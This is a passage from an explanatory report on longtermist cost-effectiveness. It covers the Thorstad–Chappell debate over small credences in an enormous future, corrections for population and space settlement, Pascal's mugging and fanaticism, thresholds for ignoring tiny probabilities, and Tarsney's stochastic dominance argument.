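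But Geruso and Spears offer the projection to show what would follow from a low birth rate, not as a forecast. They say the pattern is unlikely to continue down to the last couple, and that their point is how soon humanity could become small enough to be vulnerable. *Depopulation and longtermism* (2025), Geruso's summary of the published chapter, calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty". Another team of demographers, whom Geruso and Spears cite, gives a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300.

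Ord responds to the population correction by arguing that the most people a place can support is a rough guide to its long-run population, but probably a better one than today's trend extended for millions of years. He thinks it would be useful for Greaves and MacAskill to add a permanent collapse to their scenarios, but that this would hardly change the expected value. With a 90 per cent credence in 30 billion future lives and a 10 per cent credence in 10¹⁴, the expected number is still about 10¹³. Ord rejects using the most likely population in place of the average, without disputing the demographers' evidence.

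Population models also affect how extinction compares with smaller disasters. Alexandrie and Maya Eden divide the percentage of future lives that a catastrophe costs by the percentage of current lives it costs. The ratio is 1 for extinction. A disaster that kills half of humanity has a lower ratio only if the population at least partly recovers. None of the three standard models they examine predicts a recovery if people, factories and natural resources are all destroyed in the same proportion, because the survivors are no richer or poorer per head and have no economic reason to have larger families. Preventing such a disaster could be as good a use of money as preventing extinction, even if the future population would be enormous.

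Space settlement avoids the limits of Earth, but Thorstad thinks it would spread more slowly than Tarsney assumed, because settlers with plenty of land and resources have little reason to leave soon. If a new colony takes a thousand years to fill up and the next star is five light years away, settlement spreads at 0.005 times the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's speed. This cuts the number of stars reached by any date by a factor of 8,000. For Tarsney's $1 million donation to do more good than public health spending, the rate of nullifying events must then be below 0.0000145 a year instead of 0.000135. At a rate of 0.000135, the donation would yield about two QALYs, compared with 10,000 from public health.

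The donation's value depends on the fourth power of the rate, so a modestly safer future makes up for a much slower expansion, and the threshold moves by a factor of nine rather than 8,000. The correction also assumes human settlers, and Thorstad points out that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space.

### How much the corrections take away

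In the blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that the corrections lower the estimates by only a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which matters little when the estimates are so large. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Averting a catastrophe now is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. Someone who starts with an estimate of 10⁵² future people would still expect 10⁵⁰, and so would reach the same conclusion.

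According to this reply, danger and low birth rates do reduce the value of survival, but not by enough to matter. Whether the reply succeeds depends on the estimate to which the reduction is applied. In Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, with 10²⁴ future lives, pandemic preparedness beats bednets by a factor of eight billion, so it would still be ahead if its value fell a hundredfold or even a millionfold. In their most cautious estimate, it is slightly behind bednets even before any reduction.

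The loss is limited to a factor of a hundred only because the calculation assumes a 10 per cent chance of near-perfect safety. Without that assumption, it can be far larger. Thorstad calculates that a 20 per cent risk per century would reduce a Milky Way scenario from 10³⁶ lives to about 4 × 10²⁵, more than ten orders of magnitude. Whether a small credence in lasting safety is enough to keep the estimate large is therefore a separate question.

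Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the future need not be long to be valuable, because a civilisation with advanced technology and many happy digital minds might produce enormous value within 10,000 years and then die out. This contradicts the assumption that each century is worth about as much as the present one. But if risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, the argument would help only if the digital minds arrived within the next few centuries, because the chance of surviving even 5,000 years would be about 1 in 70,000.

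A commenter on the post grants that these replies may work, but says they change the argument. The original version assumed only a dangerous technology and many future people. The new one also assumes a technology powerful enough to remove every other risk, people who use it well, and descendants who choose to become numerous. Donors who doubt that superintelligent AI is possible have much less reason to accept this version, and the commenter knows of no serious cost-effectiveness estimate that accounts for all these conditions.

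## Whether a small credence in an enormous future is enough

A hypothesis that is probably false can still determine the result of an expected value calculation. A hypothesis given 1 per cent credence can account for nearly all of the total expected value, as with the unknown rate of nullifying events.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) generalises this in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He argues that no amount of support for a low-stakes model can establish that the expected stakes are low, because a rival model with vast stakes can outweigh it even at 1 per cent credence. On his view, critics have to show either that every such rival is vanishingly unlikely or that an equally credible model with equally vast losses cancels it.

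Chappell applies the rule to a dilemma he takes from the philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth. If existential risk is low, humanity will probably survive without help. If it is high and will stay high, preventing one catastrophe only gives humanity a little time before the next. He replies that a modest credence in the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will later fall to a low level, is enough to make the expected stakes high.

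The rule also favours causes other than existential risk. Chappell thinks it supports giving some weight to models in which economic growth compounds for a very long time, or in which a larger population now means a larger one for ever. Saving lives with bednets might also enlarge the future population, so anyone who uses the rule against bednets has to apply it to their long-run effects as well. The usual comparison leaves those effects out.

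### Tarsney's minimum credences

Tarsney makes the same argument with numbers. For each uncertain quantity in his model, he asks how much credence a reasonable person must give to values that favour the longtermist, rather than choosing a single value. He suggests a credence of at least 1 in 1,000 that humanity will settle space if it survives the next thousand years and, given settlement, at least 1 in 1,000 that the rate of nullifying events will be no higher than one per million years.

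He also suggests a credence of at least 1 in a million in what he calls the Dyson Spheres scenario, in which satellites capture most of each star's energy and power computers that run simulated minds. Each star would support about 10²⁴ QALYs a year, compared with 300 million in his main model. He keeps his cautious values for everything else, including the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that a $1 million donation makes the difference.

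| Favourable assumptions | Joint credence | Minimum value of the donation, compared with public health |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 times |
| Settlement and a low rate of nullifying events | 1 in a million | 47 times |
| Settlement and simulated minds | 1 in a billion | 1,100 times |
| All three | 1 in a trillion | 158 billion times |

The last figure starts from the case with settlement and the low rate of nullifying events, where the donation is worth about 47 million times as much as public health. The simulated minds multiply that by 3 × 10¹⁵, and the credence of 1 in a trillion reduces the product to 158 billion. Tarsney assumes that the favourable conditions are independent or tend to occur together, and that the less populous outcomes are not bad on average.

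One anonymous referee would have given the simulated minds far less credence, perhaps as little as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but he admits that his own minimums are partly subjective. Raising a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to one half would require evidence as strong as seeing a stranger correctly predict about 3,300 coin tosses in a row. Probably nobody knows enough about future technology to justify a credence that resistant to evidence.

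A sceptic who rejects the simulated minds can dismiss the 158 billion figure, but the donation is still 47 times better in the second row, which does not depend on them. To reverse that result while accepting Tarsney's credence in settlement, the sceptic would have to put the chance of a low rate of nullifying events below about 1 in 47,000. That is a confident view about civilisation thousands of years from now, though much less extreme than the referee's.

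### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad criticises this way of arguing in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis was implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. In his view, defenders who respond by giving it a 1 per cent credence have made up a probability instead of providing the argument they needed. He gives three reasons for rejecting this practice.

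Thorstad first points out that anyone can invent an extreme story. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss. Critics replied that some other god might punish those believers. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The sensible response is to say that this story is wildly implausible, not to invent a cheerful one to offset it. The debate therefore has to be about which stories are plausible.

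Thorstad's second reason is that detailed claims about the far future deserve very low credences by default. There are countless such claims, and most must be improbable because they exclude one another. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims: existential risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a credence near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

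This reason has less force against broad claims than against detailed stories. Each ticket in a large lottery has a tiny chance of winning, but the chance that an even-numbered ticket wins is about one half. Humanity might become safe through better institutions, defensive technology or settling other star systems, and the chance that at least one of these works is higher than the chance that any particular one does. The claims in Thorstad's list also support one another. Three independent claims with a 10 per cent chance each have a joint chance of 1 in 1,000. If the first has a 10 per cent chance and its truth would raise the chance of each of the others to 50 per cent, the joint chance is 2.5 per cent.

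Finally, Thorstad argues that every appeal to a small credence reduces the expected value longtermists can claim. A 1 per cent credence reduces it by two orders of magnitude, and longtermists make such appeals about future risk, future population, the right theory of choice and the right moral theory. In the strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", several objections can together remove longtermism's advantage even if none would defeat it alone.

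On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, AI work is 40 trillion times better than bednets if there are 10²⁴ future lives. If the case relied on six separate claims, each given 1 per cent credence, AI work would still be 40 times better, but a seventh such claim would make it worse than bednets. With 10¹⁴ lives, the initial factor is 4,000, so AI work remains better after one such claim but not after two. However, each doubt should be counted only once, and the figure of 10²⁴ already allows for doubts about space settlement.

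Thorstad adds that longtermists often need to show that reducing existential risk is much better than the alternatives, not just slightly better. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, argue that when the stakes are high enough, people ought to choose one of the best options even if they also have other duties. That argument depends on a large advantage, so it would fail well before the advantage disappeared entirely.

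### Chappell's answer

In comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell says that Thorstad misread him, and that he was explaining how expected value works and used 1 per cent as an illustration for readers who find it reasonable. He had objected to an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Chappell argues that neither description undermines the longtermist's calculation, because a critic has to defend a negligible credence in the hypothesis. He calls the mistake the "best model fallacy", which means picking the most credible model and calculating as if it were certainly true.

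Thorstad replied that academic readers already know how uncertainty works. He said he had not named a probability because his paper did not contain enough argument to support one, and he wanted readers to judge for themselves. Chappell denies that Thorstad's low starting credence is the default that everyone else must argue against. Another commenter said that lasting safety differs from endless carols because people want to avoid disasters and will work towards safety, while hardly anyone would work towards the carols.

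Chappell is right about the logic, but whether 1 per cent is enough depends on the other numbers. The biosecurity programme in the previous section cost $250 per life year if the danger never ended, but about $1.60 if it lasted two centuries and the risk then fell to 0.1 per cent a century. A donor needs a credence of only about 1 per cent in the safer future for the programme to match a health charity that provides a life year for $100.

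Those costs use the highest estimate of biological risk, 2 per cent a century. At the survey's lowest estimate, 0.05 per cent, both costs are forty times higher, and the donor needs a credence of about 62 per cent. If the later risk fell to 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a credence of about 6 per cent would be enough. Whether "probably false" is a decisive objection to this programme or an irrelevant one therefore depends on which estimates are right.

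### How fast the probabilities fall

In general, whether a small credence is enough depends on how quickly probability falls as the size of the future grows. If a future of size N has probability P(N), it contributes N × P(N) to the expected value. Suppose each possible future is ten times as large as the one before it and d times less likely. Its contribution is then 10/d times that of the one before.

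If d is less than 10, probability falls more slowly than 1/N, so each larger future contributes more than the one before, and the largest dominate the total. If d is exactly 10, every size contributes the same amount. If d is greater than 10, the contributions shrink and their sum stays finite, however large the futures become.

Schwitzgebel illustrates the difference with two series of possible outcomes from a $100,000 donation. In the first, the donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a trillion extra happy lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of producing ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life. The total is 5 expected lives if no future can exceed 10¹⁶ people, 39 if the limit is 10⁵⁰, and infinite if there is no limit.

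In his second series, the chance of a trillion lives is 1 in 10¹⁶, and each tenfold increase in lives is twenty times less likely than the last. The contributions to the expected value are 1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 and so on, which never add up to more than 2/10,000 of a life.

The two series differ in their starting point and in how fast the probabilities fall. With the starting point fixed at 1 in 10¹⁶ and the limit at 10⁵⁰ people, the rate of fall has the following effect.

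| Fall in probability for each tenfold increase in size | Expected lives from $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 55 million |
| 10 times | 0.0039 |
| 20 times | 0.0002 |

The same money would save 25 lives if spent on bednets, so the donation does more good if probability falls by a factor of less than about 7.5 at each step. Nobody can measure how fast probability falls for futures of 10³⁰ or 10⁵⁰ people. In the first row, half of the total comes from the largest future, and lowering the limit from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁴⁰ people reduces the total from 55 million lives to about 54,000.

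The probabilities in the table are the changes in each future's probability that the donation causes. Someone could give a vast future a 1 per cent chance and still doubt that $100,000 affects that chance. Preventing extinction has an advantage here, because every long future requires humanity to survive this century. An action that makes survival more likely raises the probability of large and small futures in roughly the same proportion. A political reform has no comparable effect, and its influence may fade much faster than the futures grow in size.

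A commenter on Chappell's post objected that giving a very long future a 10 per cent chance seems modest but requires near certainty that humanity will survive each distant century it reaches, and that this looks as overconfident as giving the long future a chance of 10⁻²⁰. The commenter later withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk can decline gradually. If the risk in century N is proportional to 1/N, no single century needs an implausibly low risk, and the expected length of the future is still infinite.

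The retraction goes too far. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Someone who began with equal credence in every constant risk per century from 0 to 100 per cent would arrive at these estimates as humanity survived each century. The chance of lasting N centuries is then 1/(N + 1). The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, which grows without limit but so slowly that it reaches only about 16 over the first billion years.

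If the risk in century N is 1/(2N) instead, the first century is just as dangerous, but the expected number rises to about 3,600. If the risk in later centuries were c/N for a constant c greater than 1, such as 2/N, the sum would be finite even over infinitely many centuries. Growth in the value of each century matters more. With the first set of risks, if a century's value grew with the square of the time elapsed, the first billion years would be worth about fifty trillion times the present century.

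### Weitzman's theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much consumption society should give up now to have one more unit in an uncertain future. In his model, an extra unit is worth more the poorer people are, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Climate scientists have limited data, so they have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as their average. Uncertainty about the spread produces a fat tail, meaning extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve with a known spread. For example, if researchers know the average but have only five observations to estimate the spread from, a standard Bayesian calculation gives about a 1-in-500 chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations above the average. With a known spread, the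 chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

In the theorem, as disasters get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the rising value of consumption, so the product of the two grows without limit. Weitzman caps how much a catastrophe can matter, then shows that the amount society should give up rises towards infinity as the cap rises.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on both the fat tail and the assumption that losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend almost everything it has to avert even the remotest chance of a deadly asteroid impact. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of extra consumption has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't prove that a danger deserves overwhelming priority.

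Humanity's future probably has a maximum size too, because the reachable universe contains limited matter and energy. Its value is therefore finite on most assumptions, but the answer is still sensitive to a limit nobody knows. Tarsney chose minimum credences for this reason, since full probability distributions would have made his result extremely sensitive to their tails, which he could only have guessed.

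### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

One way to stop the largest futures from dominating is to give them lower priors, meaning lower credences before considering the evidence at hand. Several people have proposed that priors should fall as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a rule in 2007 in response to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger makes an astronomically large promise or threat to get your money.

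Hanson suggests that if N people's fates depend on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position, so you should start with a credence of about 1/N that you are that person. This credence shrinks in proportion as N grows, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Evidence can overcome such a prior. If 10²⁴ lives depend on a choice, the starting credence is 10⁻²⁴, and raising it to one half takes evidence as strong as correctly predicting about 80 coin tosses. Repeated telescope observations of an approaching asteroid could provide that much evidence, but a chain of plausible arguments about space settlement probably could not, and a stranger's promise is even less likely to. The problem with the rule is that it treats a person's importance as a matter of chance, although people today already have strong evidence that they live before any settlement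 of the galaxy.

In an appendix to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that even slight doubt about rules of this kind undermines them. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that probability falls twentyfold for each tenfold increase in size, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it falls only fivefold. In the donation example, the second possibility contributes 1 per cent of 55 million lives, or 550,000 expected lives, and the first adds almost nothing. You would have to be extremely confident in the stricter rule to avoid this result.

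This is Chappell's argument applied to rules for choosing priors, and the same reply is available. A person who thinks probability should fall quickly can also give very little credence to rules that make it fall more slowly. Chappell says that people may assign vanishingly low credences when they sincerely think them warranted, and he is inclined to dismiss Pascal's muggers on that basis. He reasonably finds lasting safety far more credible than a mugger's promise, but that is the kind of plausibility judgement Thorstad asked for.

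Without any such limit, the expected number of future people would be infinite if, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, the chance of creating infinitely many happy minds is above zero. A reader of the post points out that this possibility remains whatever anyone does, so every action has infinite expected value. The calculation then gives no reason to prefer reducing existential risk to buying bednets.

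### Correcting noisy estimates

A prior also affects how far to trust a cost-effectiveness estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors should treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they already know about how much good such projects usually do. The rougher the estimate, the closer their conclusion should stay to the prior.

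If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

(τ² × x + σ² × m) ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where x is the estimate, σ is its typical error, m is the centre of the prior and τ is the prior's spread. Estimates of longtermist projects vary by many factors of ten, so it makes sense to measure all four in orders of magnitude.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a project is 10 orders of magnitude, or ten billion times, better than bednets. The typical error in such estimates is 3 orders of magnitude. The donor's prior is centred on 0, meaning that a typical project is as good as bednets, with a spread of 1 order of magnitude. The formula gives (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 1, which is one order of magnitude, so the donor should think the project equally likely to be more or less than ten times as good as bednets.

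That figure is the median, but an expected value calculation needs the mean. The donor's remaining uncertainty has a variance of 0.9 (1 × 9 ÷ 10), so there is a small chance that the project is thousands of times better than bednets. This chance raises the mean to 10 to the power of 1 + 0.9 × 2.303 ÷ 2, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The result is about 2 orders of magnitude, or 109 times as good as bednets. The mean is therefore about one order of magnitude above the median and eight below the original estimate of ten.

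The result depends heavily on both spreads, as the following examples show for the same estimate of ten billion.

| Spread of the prior | Typical error of the estimate | Median multiple of bednets | Mean multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 380,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 109 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,200 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 3 | 100,000 | 15 billion |

In the last row, the mean is higher than the analyst's original estimate because the wide prior itself has a mean of about 23 billion. A donor with that prior expects a project to be billions of times better than bednets before seeing any estimate of it. A donor who finds this absurd has a good reason to choose a narrower prior, or one whose tail ends sooner. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* concluded that the right amount of trust in an estimate depends greatly on how one models both the quality of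 projects and the noise.

Choosing the best-looking project makes the problem worse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest is likely to be too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If a hundred projects are all exactly as good as bednets and the typical error is 3 orders of magnitude, the best-looking one will on average seem about 7.5 orders of magnitude better than bednets, or about thirty million times.

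Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards a prior before choosing. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that this is unlikely to solve the problem in practice. The adjustment is simple once a donor has a sound prior and knows the size of the errors, but finding these may be harder than solving the original problem.

Evaluators can check old estimates for health programmes against data and learn how large the errors tend to be. GiveWell examined a leading set of such estimates for aid programmes and found serious flaws, as it reports in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Nobody can do the same for projects meant to benefit people a million years from now, so donors have to base their prior on other projects, which may be nothing like these.

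## Whether tiny probabilities should decide a choice

A donor may settle every estimate and still refuse to act on the result. Suppose she accepts Tarsney's cautious figure, on which a $1 million grant has a chance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion, of making the difference between extinction and survival. The same money would save about 333 lives through vitamin A supplements. The grant has the higher expected value if more than about 17 quadrillion lives depend on humanity's survival, and she thinks they do. But the grant will almost certainly achieve nothing, and she may doubt that so remote a chance should outweigh saving 333 people.

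Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger finite good such that a gamble with that probability of the larger good, and otherwise nothing, is better than the smaller good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept fanaticism. Barrett rejects it in *In Defence of Moderation* and thinks that reflection strengthens the case against it.

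Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal puts the chance that he is honest at one in ten quadrillion, the mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life, and handing over the wallet gains Pascal a hundred expected days. Under Hanson's rule, which lowers the probability as the promise grows, Pascal could keep his wallet, but a fanatic whose probability stays fixed would have to hand it over.

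### A chain of small trades

Fanaticism is hard to reject, even though it sounds absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. Each time you accept, he makes another offer that multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a thousandth.

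| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worth making, yet after 50,000 of them you have exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. You could accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You could refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. Or you could say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who preferred each new ticket to the old one, but the first to the last, would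 pay for a series of trades that left them with the ticket they started with.

Timidity seems the most sensible of these views, but it can require rejecting what looks like a clear improvement. A timid person holds that, at some point, no increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas test this with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives but, in one win out of a hundred, saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the usual result by ten and reducing the unlucky result by one life, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original raffle has to reject at least one of those changes, even though each has only a one in a thousand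 chance of reducing the number of lives saved, and then only by one.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's objections

Other arguments for fanaticism start from choices closer to those a donor faces. In an example from *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, a donor can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of making vastly many blissful lives possible. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that people who always reject the research in such cases face severe problems. For example, they must either accept one bet and refuse another that differs only in having every prize multiplied by the same number, or let absurdly small differences in probability reverse their preferences.

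If there is a limit to how much the good in the world can count, the weight of a vast future also depends on how much good the world already contains, including in lives that ended thousands of years ago. The donor might have to find out how good life was in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, although nothing she does can affect the Egyptians. She may even know that she would prefer the research whatever she found out, and still not prefer it before finding out.

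The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principles behind the last two arguments also count against fanaticism. The problem arises with gambles that have infinitely many possible results, such as the St Petersburg game, where somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails. A ticket saves 2 lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected total is infinite, and a fanatic who counts expected lives values the ticket above any number of lives it could save.

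Suppose a blue ticket, based on a separate coin, saves twice as many lives as a green ticket of this kind for each number of tosses. Before anyone tosses a coin, the blue ticket is plainly better. But once the fanatic has seen the blue coin's result, whatever it is, she would rather have the green ticket. She therefore starts out preferring a ticket that she knows she will reject once she sees its result, which is much like the fault Wilkinson finds in his opponents.

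*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) uses a similar case to argue that fanaticism is irrational. Suppose the fanatic could double the blue ticket's prizes, but only if she is offered a swap for the green ticket after the toss. She foresees that she would swap, so she turns the doubling down. As a result, she saves half as many lives as she could have, however the coin lands.

Russell finds that the arguments for fanaticism still work when their principles are limited to a narrower range of cases, but he thinks every remaining consistent position is very strange. Tarsney thinks a rational person may give small probabilities more or less weight, but may not accept the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism or its opposite. Since the future probably has a maximum size, donors need not decide whether a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ could ever outweigh a life, but they do need to know whether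 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻⁵ is small enough to ignore.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't think about the danger. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the approach in 2019, suggested 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, slightly more than the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row.

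The $1 million grant's probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is forty times Monton's threshold. A society-wide effort such as Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, exceeds the threshold by far more. A threshold of one in a billion would rule out the grant but not the larger effort, and Buffon's would rule out both. Even Monton's threshold is stricter than it looks, because any gift under $25,000 falls below it if the effect is proportional to the money. Fifty people giving $20,000 each would then have no reason to contribute to a grant that is worth making as a whole.

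It is therefore unclear whether the threshold applies to the gift, the grant or the whole programme. Applying it to each act separately can be disastrous. If a million people each ignore an independent 1-in-2-million risk of causing a catastrophe, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them causes it. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that people should consider each choice as part of a whole series of decisions. Over a long series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This argument is less persuasive for existential risk, because even a thousand independent projects, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction, would have only a 1 per cent chance of a single success.

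Thresholds also cause trouble when a decision has several stages. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance, and a funder ignores anything below one in a million. The project's overall chance is one in a hundred million, so she won't pay a penny towards the first breakthrough. Yet if somebody else achieved it, she might spend a large sum on the second.

A further objection is that whether an outcome counts would depend on how finely somebody describes it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a one-half probability of ten more years of happy life could count as one outcome or as countless slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. Human survival can be divided in the same way, since any fully detailed history of the next million years is extremely improbable.

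Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, tail discounting, although they do not endorse it. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how the outcomes are described. But tail discounting does not exclude the $1 million grant. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of survival, neither outcome lies wholly in the tails, so moving 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of probability from extinction to survival still counts in full. Tail discounting can have a larger effect on the estimated size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁸ lives depends on a one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, and a tail threshold of one in a million would exclude that possibility.

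A critic could instead ignore small changes in probability, whatever the starting probability. Tarsney shows that this makes preferences circular. Suppose people always prefer saving one extra life for certain to changing the probability of any outcome, however important, by one in a million. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely cases. By this rule, saving one more life in every case while losing a million lives in case 1 is an improvement. Saving another life in every case while losing a million lives in case 2 is a further improvement, and so on. After a million of these improvements, every case has gained a million lives and lost a million, so the outcome is the same as at the start.

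Refusing to act on a small probability is a separate objection from doubting the estimate of that probability, and a donor can hold either without the other. Better evidence about a grant's chance of success could remove only the doubt, and an argument for fanaticism could remove only the refusal.

### When uncertainty about everything else favours the long shot

Some long shots may be justifiable without appealing to expected value. An option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Hardly any decision theorist thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. Considered alone, neither a sure rescue nor a long shot dominates the other, because the rescue is more likely to save at least one life and the long shot is more likely to save billions.

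*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) shows that this can change for someone who cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what that total is. Suppose her uncertainty about everything she cannot affect is spread over roughly a billion lives' worth of value. Saving one life lifts the world past a given level only if everything else leaves it within one life's worth of value below that level, and the chance of that is around one in a billion at most. A long shot that succeeds lifts the world past the level from almost any distance below. If its probability of success is well above one in a billion, the long shot can give the world a higher chance of passing every level, in which case it dominates saving the one life.

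This works only if the probabilities of extreme totals fall no faster than exponentially, which excludes a bell curve. Tarsney thinks they probably fall more slowly than that, partly because the universe has no known upper limit on its size.

His worked examples use a much smaller uncertainty, with a 95 per cent chance that the background total lies within 500 lives of its central value. One gamble has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two people. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving them is above 25 per cent, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2 per cent. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead, the thresholds are 0.025 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Dominance therefore follows expected value closely in ordinary gambles, but in extreme ones it leaves more room to refuse a gamble that has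 the higher expected value.

For an astronomically large prize, the long shot starts to dominate when its probability is roughly the number of lives the safe option saves divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. The table shows this probability for figures from earlier in the report, assuming the safe option saves one life for every $3,000.

| Long shot | Probability of success | Lives the money would otherwise save | Spread of uncertainty needed for dominance, in lives |
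|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million grant, Tarsney's cautious figure | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 333 | 17 quadrillion |
| $1 million grant, Greaves and MacAskill's figure | 10⁻⁸ | 333 | 33 billion |
| $1 billion programme, Greaves and MacAskill's figure | 10⁻⁵ | 333,000 | 33 billion |

The last two rows agree because a thousand times as much money buys a thousand times as much of both options. Unlike one with a fixed threshold, this approach usually leads to the same conclusion about a small gift and the programme it belongs to.

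Whether the long shots dominate depends on how uncertain people should be about the rest of the world. In 2019, Tarsney treated a spread of a billion lives as a conservative minimum, which is too small for the long shot to dominate in any row of the table. But nobody knows how many animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on balance, so the true spread could be far larger. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he judged a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to be borderline.

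Tarsney's 2026 book is more favourable to the long shot. It compares saving one life for about $3,500 with spending the same sum on reducing existential risk. After allowing for a 1-in-100 chance that survival leads to a vast future, his cautious inputs give a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and his optimistic ones 3.5 × 10⁻¹². These probabilities would require spreads of about 700 trillion and 290 billion lives, respectively. His threshold lies between the two probabilities, but he thinks a careful analysis would very likely favour reducing existential risk.

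The argument applies only to people who add up value impartially across the universe. Someone who does not count distant aliens or long-dead animals has much less background uncertainty and can still choose the sure rescue. The argument also implies that a donor's duty depends on places she cannot affect, which is close to what Wilkinson finds strange in the Egyptian example. Tarsney accepts this because he trusts stochastic dominance more than any intuition about long shots.

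### Risk aversion

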